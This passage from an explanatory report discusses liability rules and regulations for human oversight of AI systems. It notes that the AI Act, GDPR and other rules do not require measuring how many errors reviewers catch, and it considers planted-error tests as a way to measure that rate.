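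Htin would shift the duties to organisations. A deployer that put a person in the loop would be negligent unless it had designed the work for human limits and trained the person on the system's failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer had been negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system and report its failures.

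Some laws already contain ideas similar to these proposals. Texas protects developers from liability if they comply with a recognised framework, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. This gives companies a clear target, but it could also protect a developer whose paperwork is complete and whose users catch hardly any errors, unless the framework requires evidence about those users.

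### Whether any regulator requires a measured catch rate

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR and Washington's rule do not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate the system is, so a deployer could know the system's error rate without knowing how many of those errors its reviewers catch.

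Rules for particular industries come closer. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software that marks suspicious spots in medical images recommends studying how well doctors read the images with and without it. These studies measure the software's net effect, so a hospital cannot work out the catch rate from them. Airports that insert test images of weapons get a catch rate for each screener, and the EDPS suggests the same technique as one option for people who oversee automated decisions.

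The coming European standards could go further by specifying how a provider must show that people can oversee its system effectively. A standard might require a pre-sale test with planted errors, followed by a paired-error audit at the deployer's site. It would have to set a separate required catch rate for each use, because some errors do far more harm than others.
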